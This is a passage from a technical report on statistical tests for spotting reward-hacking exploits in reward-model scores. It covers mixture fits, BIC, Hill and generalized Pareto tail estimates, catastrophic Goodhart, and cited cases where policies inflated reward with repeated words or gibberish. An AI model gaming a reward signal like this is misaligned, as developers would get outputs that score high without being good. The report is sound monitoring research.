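λ = 2 × (log-likelihood of the two-group fit − log-likelihood of the one-group fit)

The statistic can't be negative if the program finds the best fit, because the two-group model includes a single group as a special case. Samuel Wilks showed in 1938 that, in ordinary problems with large samples, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution under the null hypothesis. The degrees of freedom equal the number of extra unknowns. The two-group model has three, so the cutoff for a 5% false-alarm rate would be 7.8.

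Wilks's theorem doesn't apply to mixtures. *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (Shi and Drton, 2024) reviews the reasons. One is that the theorem requires a single well-defined set of true values, but a single group corresponds to many settings of the two-group model. The second group may have a share of zero, in which case its mean could be anything, or both groups may have the same mean and standard deviation, in which case the share could be anything.

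A second problem is that the likelihood has no maximum when the groups can have different standard deviations. A program can center one group on a single score and shrink its standard deviation toward zero, which makes the density at that score grow without limit. Whole-number scores from a judge make this worse, because a group can shrink onto a value that many outputs share. Software prevents this by setting a minimum standard deviation or by requiring both groups to have the same standard deviation.

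The minimum variance affects the false-alarm rate. Shi and Drton cite simulations by Feng and McCulloch (1994) in which the statistic followed a distribution between chi-squared with four and five degrees of freedom when the minimum variance was 10⁻⁶, and between five and six when it was 10⁻¹⁰. They also cite McLachlan's suggestion of six degrees of freedom for groups with different variances. If six is right, a test with the textbook cutoff of 7.8 flags 25% of batches from a single normal distribution instead of 5%.

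Even a much simpler version has no fixed limiting distribution. Suppose ordinary scores are known to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the second group has standard deviation 1 and an unknown share and mean. As the number of scores grows, λ increases without limit even when no second group exists. *On a surprising behavior of the likelihood ratio test* (2025) credits the first observation of this divergence to a 1985 paper by Hartigan, co-author of the dip test. Later proofs established that λ grows in proportion to ln ln n, which is only 1.8 for 512 scores and 2.6 for a million. The lack of a standard table is a bigger practical problem than this slow growth. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) describes a limiting distribution when the second group's parameters must stay within fixed bounds, but it depends on the true parameters of the first group.

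The *parametric bootstrap* replaces the missing theory with simulation:

1. Fit a single normal distribution to the batch, fit two groups, and calculate λ.
2. Draw 999 artificial batches of the same size from the fitted single distribution.
3. Fit one group and two groups to each artificial batch and calculate its λ.
4. Count the artificial batches whose λ is at least as large as the real one, add one, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

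For normal distributions, a single simulation with batches of 512 gives a cutoff for every training step, which avoids the delay of running a thousand pairs of fits at each one. This works because shifting or stretching all the scores changes both fits in the same way and leaves λ unchanged, provided that any minimum standard deviation scales with the data. Shi and Drton warn that the bootstrap isn't always valid where the standard theory fails, so this shortcut shouldn't be used for harder questions, such as whether a batch has two groups or three.

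The *split likelihood-ratio test* is an alternative that needs no simulation. It divides the scores in two, fits two groups to the first half, and compares the likelihood of the second half under that fit with its likelihood under the best single normal distribution for the second half. At the 5% level, the test reports two groups if twice the difference between the log-likelihoods exceeds −2 ln 0.05, or about 6.0. The false-alarm rate is at most 5% at any sample size, and a group that collapses onto one score in the first half does not raise the likelihood of the second. Shi and Drton prove that, for large samples, the test detects differences of the same order of size as the ordinary likelihood-ratio test. Splitting the scores still causes a serious loss of power for small clusters. In the running example at a 1% share, each half contains only two or three exploits.

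### BIC in the running example

Many programs use the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) instead of a test. It subtracts the fit from a penalty for complexity:

BIC = k ln n − 2 × log-likelihood

where k is the number of unknowns and n the number of scores. The model with the lower BIC wins. One normal distribution has two unknowns and a two-group mixture has five, so with 512 scores λ must exceed 3 ln 512, or 18.7, for BIC to choose two groups.

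The following table gives the average λ for the running example's true mixture against the best single normal distribution. The figures are calculations for this example, and fitting the unknowns would add a few points to each.

| Exploit share | Expected exploits among 512 | Average λ | Average λ above BIC's penalty of 18.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 | 12 | No |
| 1% | 5 | 27 | Yes |
| 5% | 26 | 110 | Yes |

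The average exceeds the penalty at a share of about 0.7%, compared with 34% for the dip test. The improvement comes from assuming a normal shape. Under a single normal distribution with the batch's mean and variance, a score of 5 or 6 is almost impossible, so even a few such scores are strong evidence for a second group.

For the same reason, the result at a 1% share varies widely between batches. It depends on about five outputs, and λ has a standard deviation of about 18. If a batch happens to contain two or three exploits, λ will often be below the penalty. False alarms would be rare if ordinary scores were normally distributed. Under McLachlan's approximation with six degrees of freedom, λ exceeds 18.7 in about 0.5% of batches without an exploit.

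### Skewed scores

Reward scores often aren't normally distributed, even within one group. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, scored by a reward model that stands in for true quality. The score distributions differed visibly from a normal one even after adjustment for their mean and variance. Yano and colleagues applied a formal test of fit to the scores of math answers from the Pythia 12B model. The scores that their Skywork reward model based on Qwen3-8B gave to incorrect answers were compatible with a normal distribution for only 8.6% of problems, and with a skewed version of it for 41%.

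In a skewed distribution, one tail is longer than the other. A single normal distribution can't match this shape because it is symmetric, but two can, with a narrow one covering the bulk of the scores and a wider one covering the long tail. Adding the second distribution raises the likelihood sharply, so selecting by BIC gives two groups although there is only one.

Skewness in a single group can raise λ more than an exploit does. For example, suppose 512 scores come from a gamma distribution, a common single-peaked shape, with a skewness of 1. A mixture with three quarters of the outputs in one group and the rest in a wider group 1.6 standard deviations higher has an average λ of about 67 relative to a single normal distribution. That is about two and a half times the average for a 1% exploit share. The bootstrap gives the same wrong answer if its artificial batches come from a normal distribution,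 because it tests whether the scores are normal, not whether they form one group.

Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem in *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*, a commentary on an earlier study. That study had fitted Gaussian mixtures to personality questionnaire data from more than 1.5 million people and identified four personality types. They applied the same procedure to artificial two-dimensional data generated from a skewed distribution with a single peak. The best mixture had seven groups, and three of them passed the study's test for "meaningful clusters". The commentary doesn't establish how far skewness affected the original result, but it shows that a further check on the fitted groups may not remove false ones.

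Researchers who study how patients or students change over time face the same ambiguity. They fit mixtures either to find real subgroups or to describe one oddly shaped population, and *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* points out that both uses rely on the same fit statistics. A developer therefore can't tell from a better fit statistic whether the second group is a real subgroup or part of one oddly shaped distribution.

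The direction of the skew helps rule out some false alarms. Across the reward models and datasets that Yano and colleagues summarize, the skewness of scores for correct or incorrect answers ranges from −1.6 to 0.41, and most values are negative. With a negative skew, the extra group covers the long lower tail, so it has the lower mean and the larger spread. A monitor that fires only when a small, narrow group appears at the top would not fire on it. A long upper tail is harder to rule out as a false alarm, and the one-token answers described earlier had one under every reward model.

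Another remedy is to give each group a more flexible shape. *Skew t Mixture Latent State-Trait Analysis* discusses distributions with adjustable skewness and tails, which may reduce the risk of finding groups that have no real meaning. But this flexibility can also make exploits harder to detect. At a 1% exploit share, the scores in the running example have a skewness of about 0.5, and a single skewed distribution can fit part of the exploit cluster as a long tail, which weakens the evidence for a second group. Using the reference scores to fix the shape of the ordinary group avoids this problem, as long as that shape stays the same during training.

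### BIC and the dip test on the same data

*A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026) compares the two methods directly, but in an unrelated field. It covers tests of whether a brain or a language model responds to a stimulus gradually or switches between two states. The data were simulated readings, not reward scores. Because the simulation determined whether each dataset was gradual or two-state, van Rooyen could count each method's errors.

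| Simulated data | Datasets | BIC chose two groups | Dip test rejected one peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual responses | 12,000 | 5,577 (46%) | 0 |
| Two states | 600 | 412 (69%) | 18 (3%) |

BIC detected far more of the two-state datasets than the dip test, which missed 97% of them. However, BIC also found two groups in nearly half of the datasets that had only gradual responses, an error the dip test never made. BIC made this error at six of the twelve gradual settings. All six had skewed readings or differences between the items in the simulated experiment.

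The decision rules weren't equally strict. Van Rooyen applied both methods at three stimulus strengths and lowered the dip test's p-value cutoff to account for the three attempts. For BIC, he required a difference of more than 10 but made no such adjustment. The percentages also depend on the settings he simulated, so they don't predict error rates for a reward model. But the pattern matches the calculations above, where the mixture fit gains its power from an assumption about shape and raises false alarms when that assumption is wrong.

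In a second set of simulations, modeled on brain recordings, Van Rooyen pooled readings from 20 simulated participants whose noise levels differed. In one gradual setting, BIC selected two groups in 90 of 100 datasets. After he divided each participant's readings by that participant's noise level, BIC selected two groups in none. This suggests that the differences in noise, which also exist in reward scores, led BIC to select two groups. The dip test never rejected a single peak in these simulations, even when two states were present, because the states were too close together to form separate peaks.

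Differences between prompts can have the same effect as differences between participants. If outputs to some prompts all score about the same while outputs to others vary widely, the pooled scores have a sharp center and long tails, and two normal distributions fit them better than one. Dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation would remove the difference in spread, but it would also shrink a lone exploit's distance from the rest, as happens with GRPO's advantages. Dividing instead by a standard deviation estimated from the reference policy's outputs to the same prompt avoids this.

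## Measuring how heavy the upper tail of a reward model is

A mixture fit describes the whole distribution of scores, so ordinary skewness can make its results misleading. Another approach uses only the highest scores and measures how quickly scores become rarer as they rise. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) began this line of work for reward models in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if extreme scores are common enough, then examined whether two reward models meet this condition.

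### Heavy and light tails

Let S(x) be the probability that a score exceeds x. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if S(x) falls more slowly than any exponential:

e^(ax) × S(x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every a > 0

Otherwise its tail is *light*. The normal and exponential distributions have light tails. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is bell-shaped like the normal but has a heavy tail. A score at least six standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in a billion draws from the normal distribution and about once in a thousand from this t-distribution.

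Many heavy tails follow a power law, S(x) ≈ C × x^(−1/ξ), where ξ is the *tail index*. The t-distribution above has ξ = 1/3, so doubling a threshold far out in the tail makes exceedances about eight times rarer. Under a standard normal distribution, doubling the threshold from 2 to 4 makes them about 700 times rarer, and doubling it from 3 to 6 makes them more than a million times rarer. Some tails, such as that of the lognormal distribution, are heavy because they fall more slowly than any exponential, but have a tail index of zero because they fall faster than any power.

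A reward model with a limited input length can score only finitely many texts, so strictly speaking its scores cannot have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues call the scores heavy-tailed when they reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well.

### High reward at almost no KL cost

Their central theorem concerns a reference policy whose scores have a heavy upper tail. For any target, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some other distribution has a mean score above the target and a KL divergence below the limit. The proof constructs one:

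1. Choose a constant c and a high threshold t.
2. Multiply the probability of every output that scores above t by the same factor, so that together these outputs have probability c/t.
3. Scale down the probability of all other outputs so that the total is 1.

The outputs above t contribute more than (c/t) × t = c to the mean. For large t, the KL divergence is about

(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / S(t)]

With a heavy tail, −ln S(t) grows more slowly than t, so the ratio −ln S(t)/t tends to zero. With an exponential tail, −ln S(t) grows in proportion to t, so the ratio approaches a positive constant.

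The following table applies the construction with c = 10 to the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. The last column gives the highest mean any policy could reach at the same KL divergence if the reference scores were normal with the same standard deviation, 1.73. All figures were calculated for this report.

| Threshold t | New share of outputs above t | Mean score | KL divergence | Highest mean with normal scores |
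|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 15 | 1.05 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.020 | 0.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 0.04 |

The mean is 15 rather than 10 because scores above t average about 1.5t. A large enough c would raise the mean to any level. The last column illustrates a second theorem, which says that with a light tail, limiting the KL divergence also limits the gain in reward, and the gain approaches zero as the divergence does.

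Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, which write text one token at a time and receive a reward based only on the finished text. The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't prove that training finds them. The authors think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing.

They did produce the basic pattern in one training run. They treated a reward model's score as the true quality and added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. They then trained the small model Pythia 1B on the sum, adjusting the KL penalty toward a fixed target. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" too often. Later the word filled the outputs and the reward exceeded one billion. Limiting the size of the reward would have prevented this.

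### When quality rises with the score

Kwa and colleagues write the reward model's score as the sum of true quality V and an error X. If X is heavy-tailed and V is light-tailed, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward without improving on the reference policy's quality. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. If both are light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and X is independent of V, then weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit.

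A simulation of best-of-N sampling shows the same contrast. The standard deviation of quality was twice that of the error in most settings, and N went up to 65,536. The quality of the selected sample kept rising with N when errors were normal, but rose and then fell when they were lognormal or t-distributed, with the decline beginning at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six settings.

The assumption that error is independent of quality is essential. In a counterexample from the paper, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the grader makes errors only on outputs with quality between −1 and 1. Those errors are normal with a variance of 4, so their tail is light. But they vary more than quality does, so nearly all extreme scores come from outputs in that range with large errors. As the selection threshold rises, the average quality of the selected outputs returns to 0, the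 average without selection.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) similarly found that the tail of the gap between goal and measure determines whether optimizing the measure is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) dropped the assumption that goal and error are independent. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for high scores still raises the goal, even when the two are correlated.

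In their heavy-tailed example, large errors occur mainly where true quality is low. The chance of an error above x falls as x^(−(b−1)), so a larger b means a lighter tail. If the smallest possible error is 1, the average quality of outputs scoring above a high threshold m shrinks roughly as m^(−(b−1)). At m = 10, that is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. The lighter tail therefore lowers quality more in this example, so a tail index can't rank graders by risk unless we also know how their errors relate to quality.

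### The Hill estimator

The standard way to estimate a positive tail index is the *Hill estimator*. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, choose how many of the top scores to use, k, and calculate

ξ̂ = (1/k) × [ln(s₁/sₖ₊₁) + ln(s₂/sₖ₊₁) + … + ln(sₖ/sₖ₊₁)]

The score sₖ₊₁ is the threshold. If the tail follows a power law, the logarithm of the ratio of a higher score to the threshold has an exponential distribution with mean ξ. The average of these logarithms therefore estimates ξ, with a standard error of about ξ/√k.

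Suppose the six highest scores are 20, 12, 9, 7, 6 and 5. With k = 5, the threshold is the sixth score, 5. Dividing each of the top five scores by 5 and taking natural logarithms gives 1.39, 0.88, 0.59, 0.34 and 0.18. Their average, 0.67, is the Hill estimate of how heavy the tail is, with a standard error of about 0.30. With k = 4, 3, 2 and 1, the estimates are 0.61, 0.61, 0.54 and 0.51.

A *Hill plot* shows the estimate for every k. The estimate is noisy when k is small, and when k is large it uses scores from the middle of the distribution, where the power law doesn't hold. A level stretch between these extremes suggests a heavy tail, and its height gives the index. *From Global to Tail Convergence* (2026), a study of generative models, plots the reciprocal, 1/ξ, for a target whose value is 1.5. When the model's tail matched the target, the estimate stayed near 1.5 whatever fraction of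 the sample was used. In one mismatched case, it drifted upward as the fraction grew, so the plot didn't give a single value.

The estimator always returns a positive number, even for light tails. For standard normal scores, it averages about 0.16 at a threshold of 2 and 0.05 at a threshold of 4, so the trend as the threshold rises matters more than any single value. A generalized Pareto fit can return zero or negative values, but it also produces false positives.

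The estimate also changes when every score shifts by the same amount. Adding 10 to the six scores above lowers the estimate from 0.67 to 0.30. But a reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores, so its zero point is arbitrary. GRPO's advantages would be the same after the shift. Hill estimates from two reward models are therefore comparable only if their scores are on a common scale.

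### The measured tails

Kwa and colleagues examined an OpenAssistant reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. They used Hill plots, along with probability plots that compare the sorted scores with those expected from a normal or exponential distribution.

| Scored texts | Reward model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | Pythia 1.4B | Approximately normal |
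| 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | Starling 7B-alpha | Heavier than normal; ambiguous |
| 16,000 outputs of Llama 7B-chat, up to 133 tokens | Starling 7B-alpha | Approximately normal; Hill plot never levels off |

In the ambiguous case, the Hill estimate was near 0.20 at high thresholds and fluctuated at lower ones, and the exponential plot showed one outlier. Kwa and colleagues judged the Hill plot consistent with a light tail. A value of 0.20 is weak evidence either way, because normal scores can produce it at a moderate threshold and because it would change with a different zero point. Llama's outputs are more relevant to training, since no developer starts from a policy that writes random tokens.

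Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for ordinary outputs. Its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.70, which makes it almost impossible to sample. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of

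0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats

The policy's KL divergence would be 13.35 nats (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when it uses natural logarithms), but its average reward would rise by only 0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33) ≈ 0.026. At the same KL divergence, a policy could instead always produce outputs from the top-scoring 1 in 630,000, which would raise the reward far more. The search had therefore found nothing like the theorem's enormous rewards at small KL divergence.

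Kwa and colleagues concluded that these reward models are consistent with light-tailed error, but not that a KL penalty makes training safe. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already observed that true quality declines when a policy trains too long against a small reward model. That decline should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality.

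The evidence comes from two small, old reward models and a search through a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible token sequences. Later work suggests that such a search can miss many high-scoring sequences. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored at 33.64 and 43.78 on average, compared with 17.48 for reference answers by GPT-5 and −3.42 for random tokens. Random sampling would not have found this gibberish.

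### A heavy tail is not an exploit cluster

If a reward model's score distribution has a heavy upper tail, some outputs score well above any threshold, and a policy can always gain by moving to rarer ones. An exploit cluster is a bump in the distribution around a particular score. Once all of the policy's outputs belong to the cluster, that exploit can't raise the score any further.

In the running example, both ordinary and exploit scores are normal, so the tail is light whatever share of the scores are exploits. Faria and Smith show that the highest of many scores from a mixture of two normal distributions, suitably rescaled, follows a Gumbel distribution, which is the limit for a tail index of zero. Even a perfect measurement of the tail index would therefore be zero both before and after the exploit appears.

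Real estimates use finite thresholds, where the cluster does affect the result. The next table gives the average log-ratio that the Hill estimator measures at each threshold for the running example.

| Threshold | Expected scores above it, 1% share | Estimate, no exploit | Estimate, 1% share | Estimate, 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 39 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
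| 2.5 | 8 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

When the threshold is below the cluster, the exploits raise the estimate because they lie far above the threshold. As the threshold rises into the cluster, the estimate falls quickly because few scores are much higher than the threshold.

At a 1% share, the estimate stays between 0.31 and 0.34 for all thresholds from 1.5 to 3. On a Hill plot, this would look like the level stretch of a heavy tail with an index of about 1/3, the same as the t-distribution used earlier. The estimate drops at higher thresholds, which could alert a developer to the mistake, but only about three scores in a single batch exceed 4.

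A rise in the estimate during training therefore indicates that the high scores have changed, but not how. New correct answers that form a high group would also raise the estimate. If the developer already knows the distribution of ordinary scores, counting the scores above 3 is simpler and doesn't depend on the zero point.

The tail index is better suited to assessing a grader before training. A heavy tail in the reference scores is a sign that rare outputs could earn very large rewards with little KL divergence. A light tail is only partly reassuring, because a bounded exploit can also require little divergence. If the exploit in the running example starts at 0.01% of outputs, moving every output into the cluster raises the average score by about 4 and adds only ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, of KL divergence. DeepSeek's weak KL penalty would subtract only 0.009.

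### Later uses of reward tails

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL penalty with one based on *Rényi divergence*. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average ratio. A few outputs that have become vastly more probable therefore make the Rényi divergence large. For the policies in the first table above, it rises from 9.1 to 18.3 nats while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

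They note that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tail heavy artificially by raising each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps and measured quality with a stronger reward model. Quality rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty as the policy moved away from the reference, but it rose and leveled off under Rényi penalties.

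In another experiment, they trained a policy to exploit a known weakness in an unmodified reward model. The policy's scores developed a heavier upper tail under the KL penalty than under the Rényi penalties. This suggests that exploitation can change the tail during training. However, their measure, the average of e^(a × score), would also rise if the exploits formed a cluster of bounded height.

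Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a grader most needs to be accurate in the upper tail, because training in their model weights an output with score r by e^(r/β). They had a language model compare pairs of very good answers and add rubric criteria that distinguish them. On medical questions, a policy trained with the original rubric beat a fixed competitor 21.7% of the time, and one trained with a rubric refined on four varied pairs won 34.4% of the time.

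The most direct use of the Hill estimator is in best-of-N sampling. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate the tail separately for each prompt and use it to decide how strongly to favor the highest scores. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and apply the estimator to each score's distance from the maximum:

κ̂ = (1/K) × sum over the top K scores of ln[(1 − r₍K+1₎) / (1 − rᵢ)]

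If the top four scores are 0.99, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.95 and the fifth is 0.90, κ̂ is 1.38. A large κ̂ means that many scores are close to the maximum. Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail, but in the usual convention it is a bounded tail with a tail index of −κ. Their use of "heavy tail" is therefore almost the opposite of its use in the work of Kwa and colleagues.

The estimate sets a parameter α = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀), where κ₀ is typically the median estimate across prompts. An output's chance of selection grows exponentially with its score when α is near 1 and linearly when α is near 2. With a typical steering setting of 0.1, an output scoring 1 is 148 times as likely to be selected as one scoring 0.5 under the exponential rule, and 1.8 times as likely under the linear rule.

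Hsu and colleagues tested the method on three sets of questions with checkable answers, using three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 samples per prompt. Ordinary best-of-N often lost accuracy at large N while its reward kept rising. The linear rule avoided this but stopped improving early. The adaptive method generally reached a higher peak accuracy than the linear rule and avoided the decline seen with ordinary best-of-N.

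They warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and that scores with several peaks can distort it. Both limitations matter for monitoring, because DeepSeek's training used only 16 outputs per prompt and an exploit cluster may produce several peaks. They set K to √N, so with 16 outputs K would be 4 and the standard error would be about half the estimate. If a rubric judge gives a perfect score of 1, the distance from the maximum is zero and κ̂ becomes infinite.

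## False positives when estimating the shape of a score tail

Unlike the Hill estimator, fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the highest scores works with negative values and does not depend on where zero is set, but the estimates can still mislead. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) used this method to compare the toxicity of text from four language models and got three apparent findings that did not hold up. The study did not examine reward models, but its errors came from a small sample, scores with an upper limit and a free choice of threshold, all of which are common in training.

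### Peaks over threshold

The method is called *peaks over threshold*. The analyst chooses a high threshold u, keeps only the scores above it, and records by how much each one exceeds it. For a wide range of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution* if the threshold is high enough:

P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ measures the typical size of the excesses, and ξ is the tail index. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), an exponential tail. If ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than −σ/ξ. With σ = 1, the share of exceedances more than 3 above the threshold is 16% for ξ = 0.5, 5% for ξ = 0 and 0.4% for ξ = −0.25.

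If the formula holds above a threshold u, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same ξ but with scale σ + ξ(v − u) instead of σ. Estimates of ξ from different thresholds should therefore be roughly equal, which gives a way to check the fit.

Normally distributed scores have a tail index ξ of zero in theory, but their excesses approach the exponential form very slowly. In *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, Belzile and Davison (2026) fitted the distribution to ten million normal exceedances and still obtained a clearly negative ξ. A slightly negative estimate is therefore not evidence that a grader's scores have an upper limit.

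### Five gates and two criteria

Zhou asked whether the tail index can distinguish two models that are alike in simpler respects. One of these is the mean. The other is *tail magnitude*, measured as the mean of the scores above the 90th percentile and known in finance as tail value at risk (TVaR). The study was pre-registered, meaning that Zhou fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before the main runs. A pair of models had to pass five gates:

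1. *Equal means.* The 95% confidence interval for the difference in means lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10.
2. *Equal tail magnitude.* The interval for the difference in TVaR lies entirely between −0.20 and 0.20.
3. *Enough exceedances.* Both models have at least 500 scores above the threshold, or more if the sample-size calculation requires it.
4. *Goodness of fit.* An Anderson–Darling test, which measures the gap between the data and a fitted distribution, gives a p-value above 0.05 for both models.
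5. *Stability.* Moving the threshold up or down by two percentile points changes neither model's ξ by 0.05 or more.

A pair that passed all five showed a difference in tail shape if the 95% confidence intervals for ξ did not overlap and the two estimates of ξ differed by more than 0.10.

The first two gates test whether the models are equal by requiring the whole interval to lie within fixed limits. The absence of a significant difference would not be enough evidence, because a small sample often fails to reveal a difference between means.

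### How many exceedances a comparison needs

For large samples and ξ above −0.5, the maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ from n exceedances has a standard error of (1 + ξ)/√n. The difference between two independent estimates, each from n exceedances, therefore has a standard error of (1 + ξ)√(2/n).

A two-sided test at level α reports a difference when the estimates are more than z_α/2 standard errors apart, where z_α/2 is 1.96 for a level of 5%. To do so with probability 1 − β, the true difference Δξ must be larger than this by another z_β standard errors, where z_β is 0.84 for 80% power:

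Δξ ≥ (z_α/2 + z_β)(1 + ξ)√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the bound in Zhou's protocol:

n_exc ≥ 2(z_α/2 + z_β)²(1 + ξ)² / (Δξ)²

With ξ near zero, the numerator is 2 × 2.80², or about 15.7. The last column of the table below converts Zhou's values into steps of the running example, in which about 26 of 512 scores exceed the 95th percentile.

| Difference in ξ to detect | Exceedances per model | Outputs, threshold at 95th percentile | Steps of 512 scores |
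|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 | 245 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 | 61 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 | 15 |

A developer who wants to detect a difference of 0.10 between two stages of training would have to pool about 61 steps from each. About 31 steps would be enough for a comparison with the reference policy, because the developer can generate enough reference scores before training starts to make the reference value practically exact.

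Both figures assume that the scores are independent and their distribution stays the same across the pooled steps. In training, outputs to the same prompt have similar scores and the policy keeps changing. If average scores rise over the 61 steps, the top 5% of the pooled scores come mainly from the last few steps, so the shape of the pooled tail partly reflects how fast scores rose.

A single step is nearly useless for this purpose. With 26 exceedances and a true ξ of zero, the standard error is 0.20, so estimates between −0.39 and 0.39 are unremarkable. The test reaches 80% power only when ξ differs by about 0.78 or more between two single steps. Belzile and Davison say maximum-likelihood estimates can be badly biased in small samples, and suggest at least about 20 exceedances for any fit. A single prompt with 16 outputs has, on average, less than one output above the 95th percentile.

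The bound is a minimum because Zhou's two criteria are stricter than the test used to derive it. Zhou checked the criteria on artificial data with known tail indices. When the indices were equal, at most 4% of pairs passed. When they differed by exactly 0.10, the pass rate leveled off at about 46%, since roughly half of the estimated differences fall below the required 0.10. When they differed by 0.15, 90% of pairs passed with 1,500 exceedances per model.

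### A difference that vanished with more data

Before the main study, Zhou ran a pilot with 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings that can lead models to write toxic text. The model Qwen2.5-3B completed each prompt, and a classifier called Detoxify gave each completion a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Zhou then repeated the run with random noise added to the model's internal representation of the input words.

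The estimated ξ rose from 0.69 without noise to 0.97 with moderate noise. This difference of 0.28 was almost three times the required minimum, and both fits passed the goodness-of-fit test comfortably. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

The pilot had only 100 exceedances per condition. The standard error of the difference is about 0.26 when ξ is around 0.8, so the difference in point estimates was hardly larger than one standard error and, on its own, weak evidence of an effect. The sample-size gate would have stopped the comparison before anyone saw the result. The first criterion would also have rejected the effect, because the two confidence intervals, 0.24 to 1.00 and 0.65 to 1.33, overlap widely.

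A monitor that plots ξ at every training step estimates it from about a quarter of the pilot's exceedances. The estimate would regularly jump by 0.3 between steps even if the policy stayed the same. A goodness-of-fit test does not protect against these jumps, because almost any curve fits so few points.

### Scores with an upper limit

The main study used 30,000 completions from each of four models. On Detoxify's original scale, all four models' scores appeared to have extremely heavy tails. Zhou then refitted the tails after converting each score s to its *logit*, log(s/(1 − s)), which stretches the range between 0 and 1 over the whole number line.

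| Model | ξ, original scores, 95th percentile | Goodness-of-fit p-value | ξ, logits, 99th percentile | Goodness-of-fit p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.080 | −0.004 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | 0.020 | −0.055 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.004 | −0.099 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 1.21 | 0.002 | −0.179 | 0.25 |

The original estimates of the shape parameter ξ can't be literally correct for a score that can't exceed 1. A generalized Pareto distribution has a finite mean only if ξ is below 1, so an estimate of 1.21 implies an infinite mean excess. The goodness-of-fit check rejected three of the four fits, but Qwen's passed with an estimated ξ of 0.91.

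Zhou attributes the heavy-tail readings to the upper limit. The limit clearly affects the estimate at the very top. Among Mistral-Nemo's scores above the 99th percentile, 14% were above 0.9, and the fit to scores above that percentile gave a ξ of −1.01. Zhou shows that this happens because, as the threshold approaches a limit where scores pile up, the estimate tends to −1, the value for a uniform distribution that ends at the limit.

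But a pile-up at a limit makes ξ negative, so it can't fully explain values near +1 at the 95th percentile. The change of scale from logits to probabilities is a likelier explanation. Most toxicity scores were tiny, with a mean of about 0.003 for Qwen, and a small probability is nearly equal to e raised to the power of its logit. If the logits have an exponential tail with an average excess of b, their exponentials have a power-law tail with ξ = b, so an ordinary tail in the logits becomes a heavy one in the probabilities.

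The two columns of estimates also use different thresholds, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the transformation. However, a scan over many thresholds on the logit scale gave a median estimate of −0.003 for Qwen, which supports that effect.

The tail index of a grader's scores depends on the scale the developer records them on, and the right scale depends on the question. Kwa and colleagues' theorem is about the rewards that training averages, so a developer applying it should not transform them. Rewards capped at 1 can't have a heavy tail in the theorem's sense. The logit scale is safer for describing the shape of the scores.

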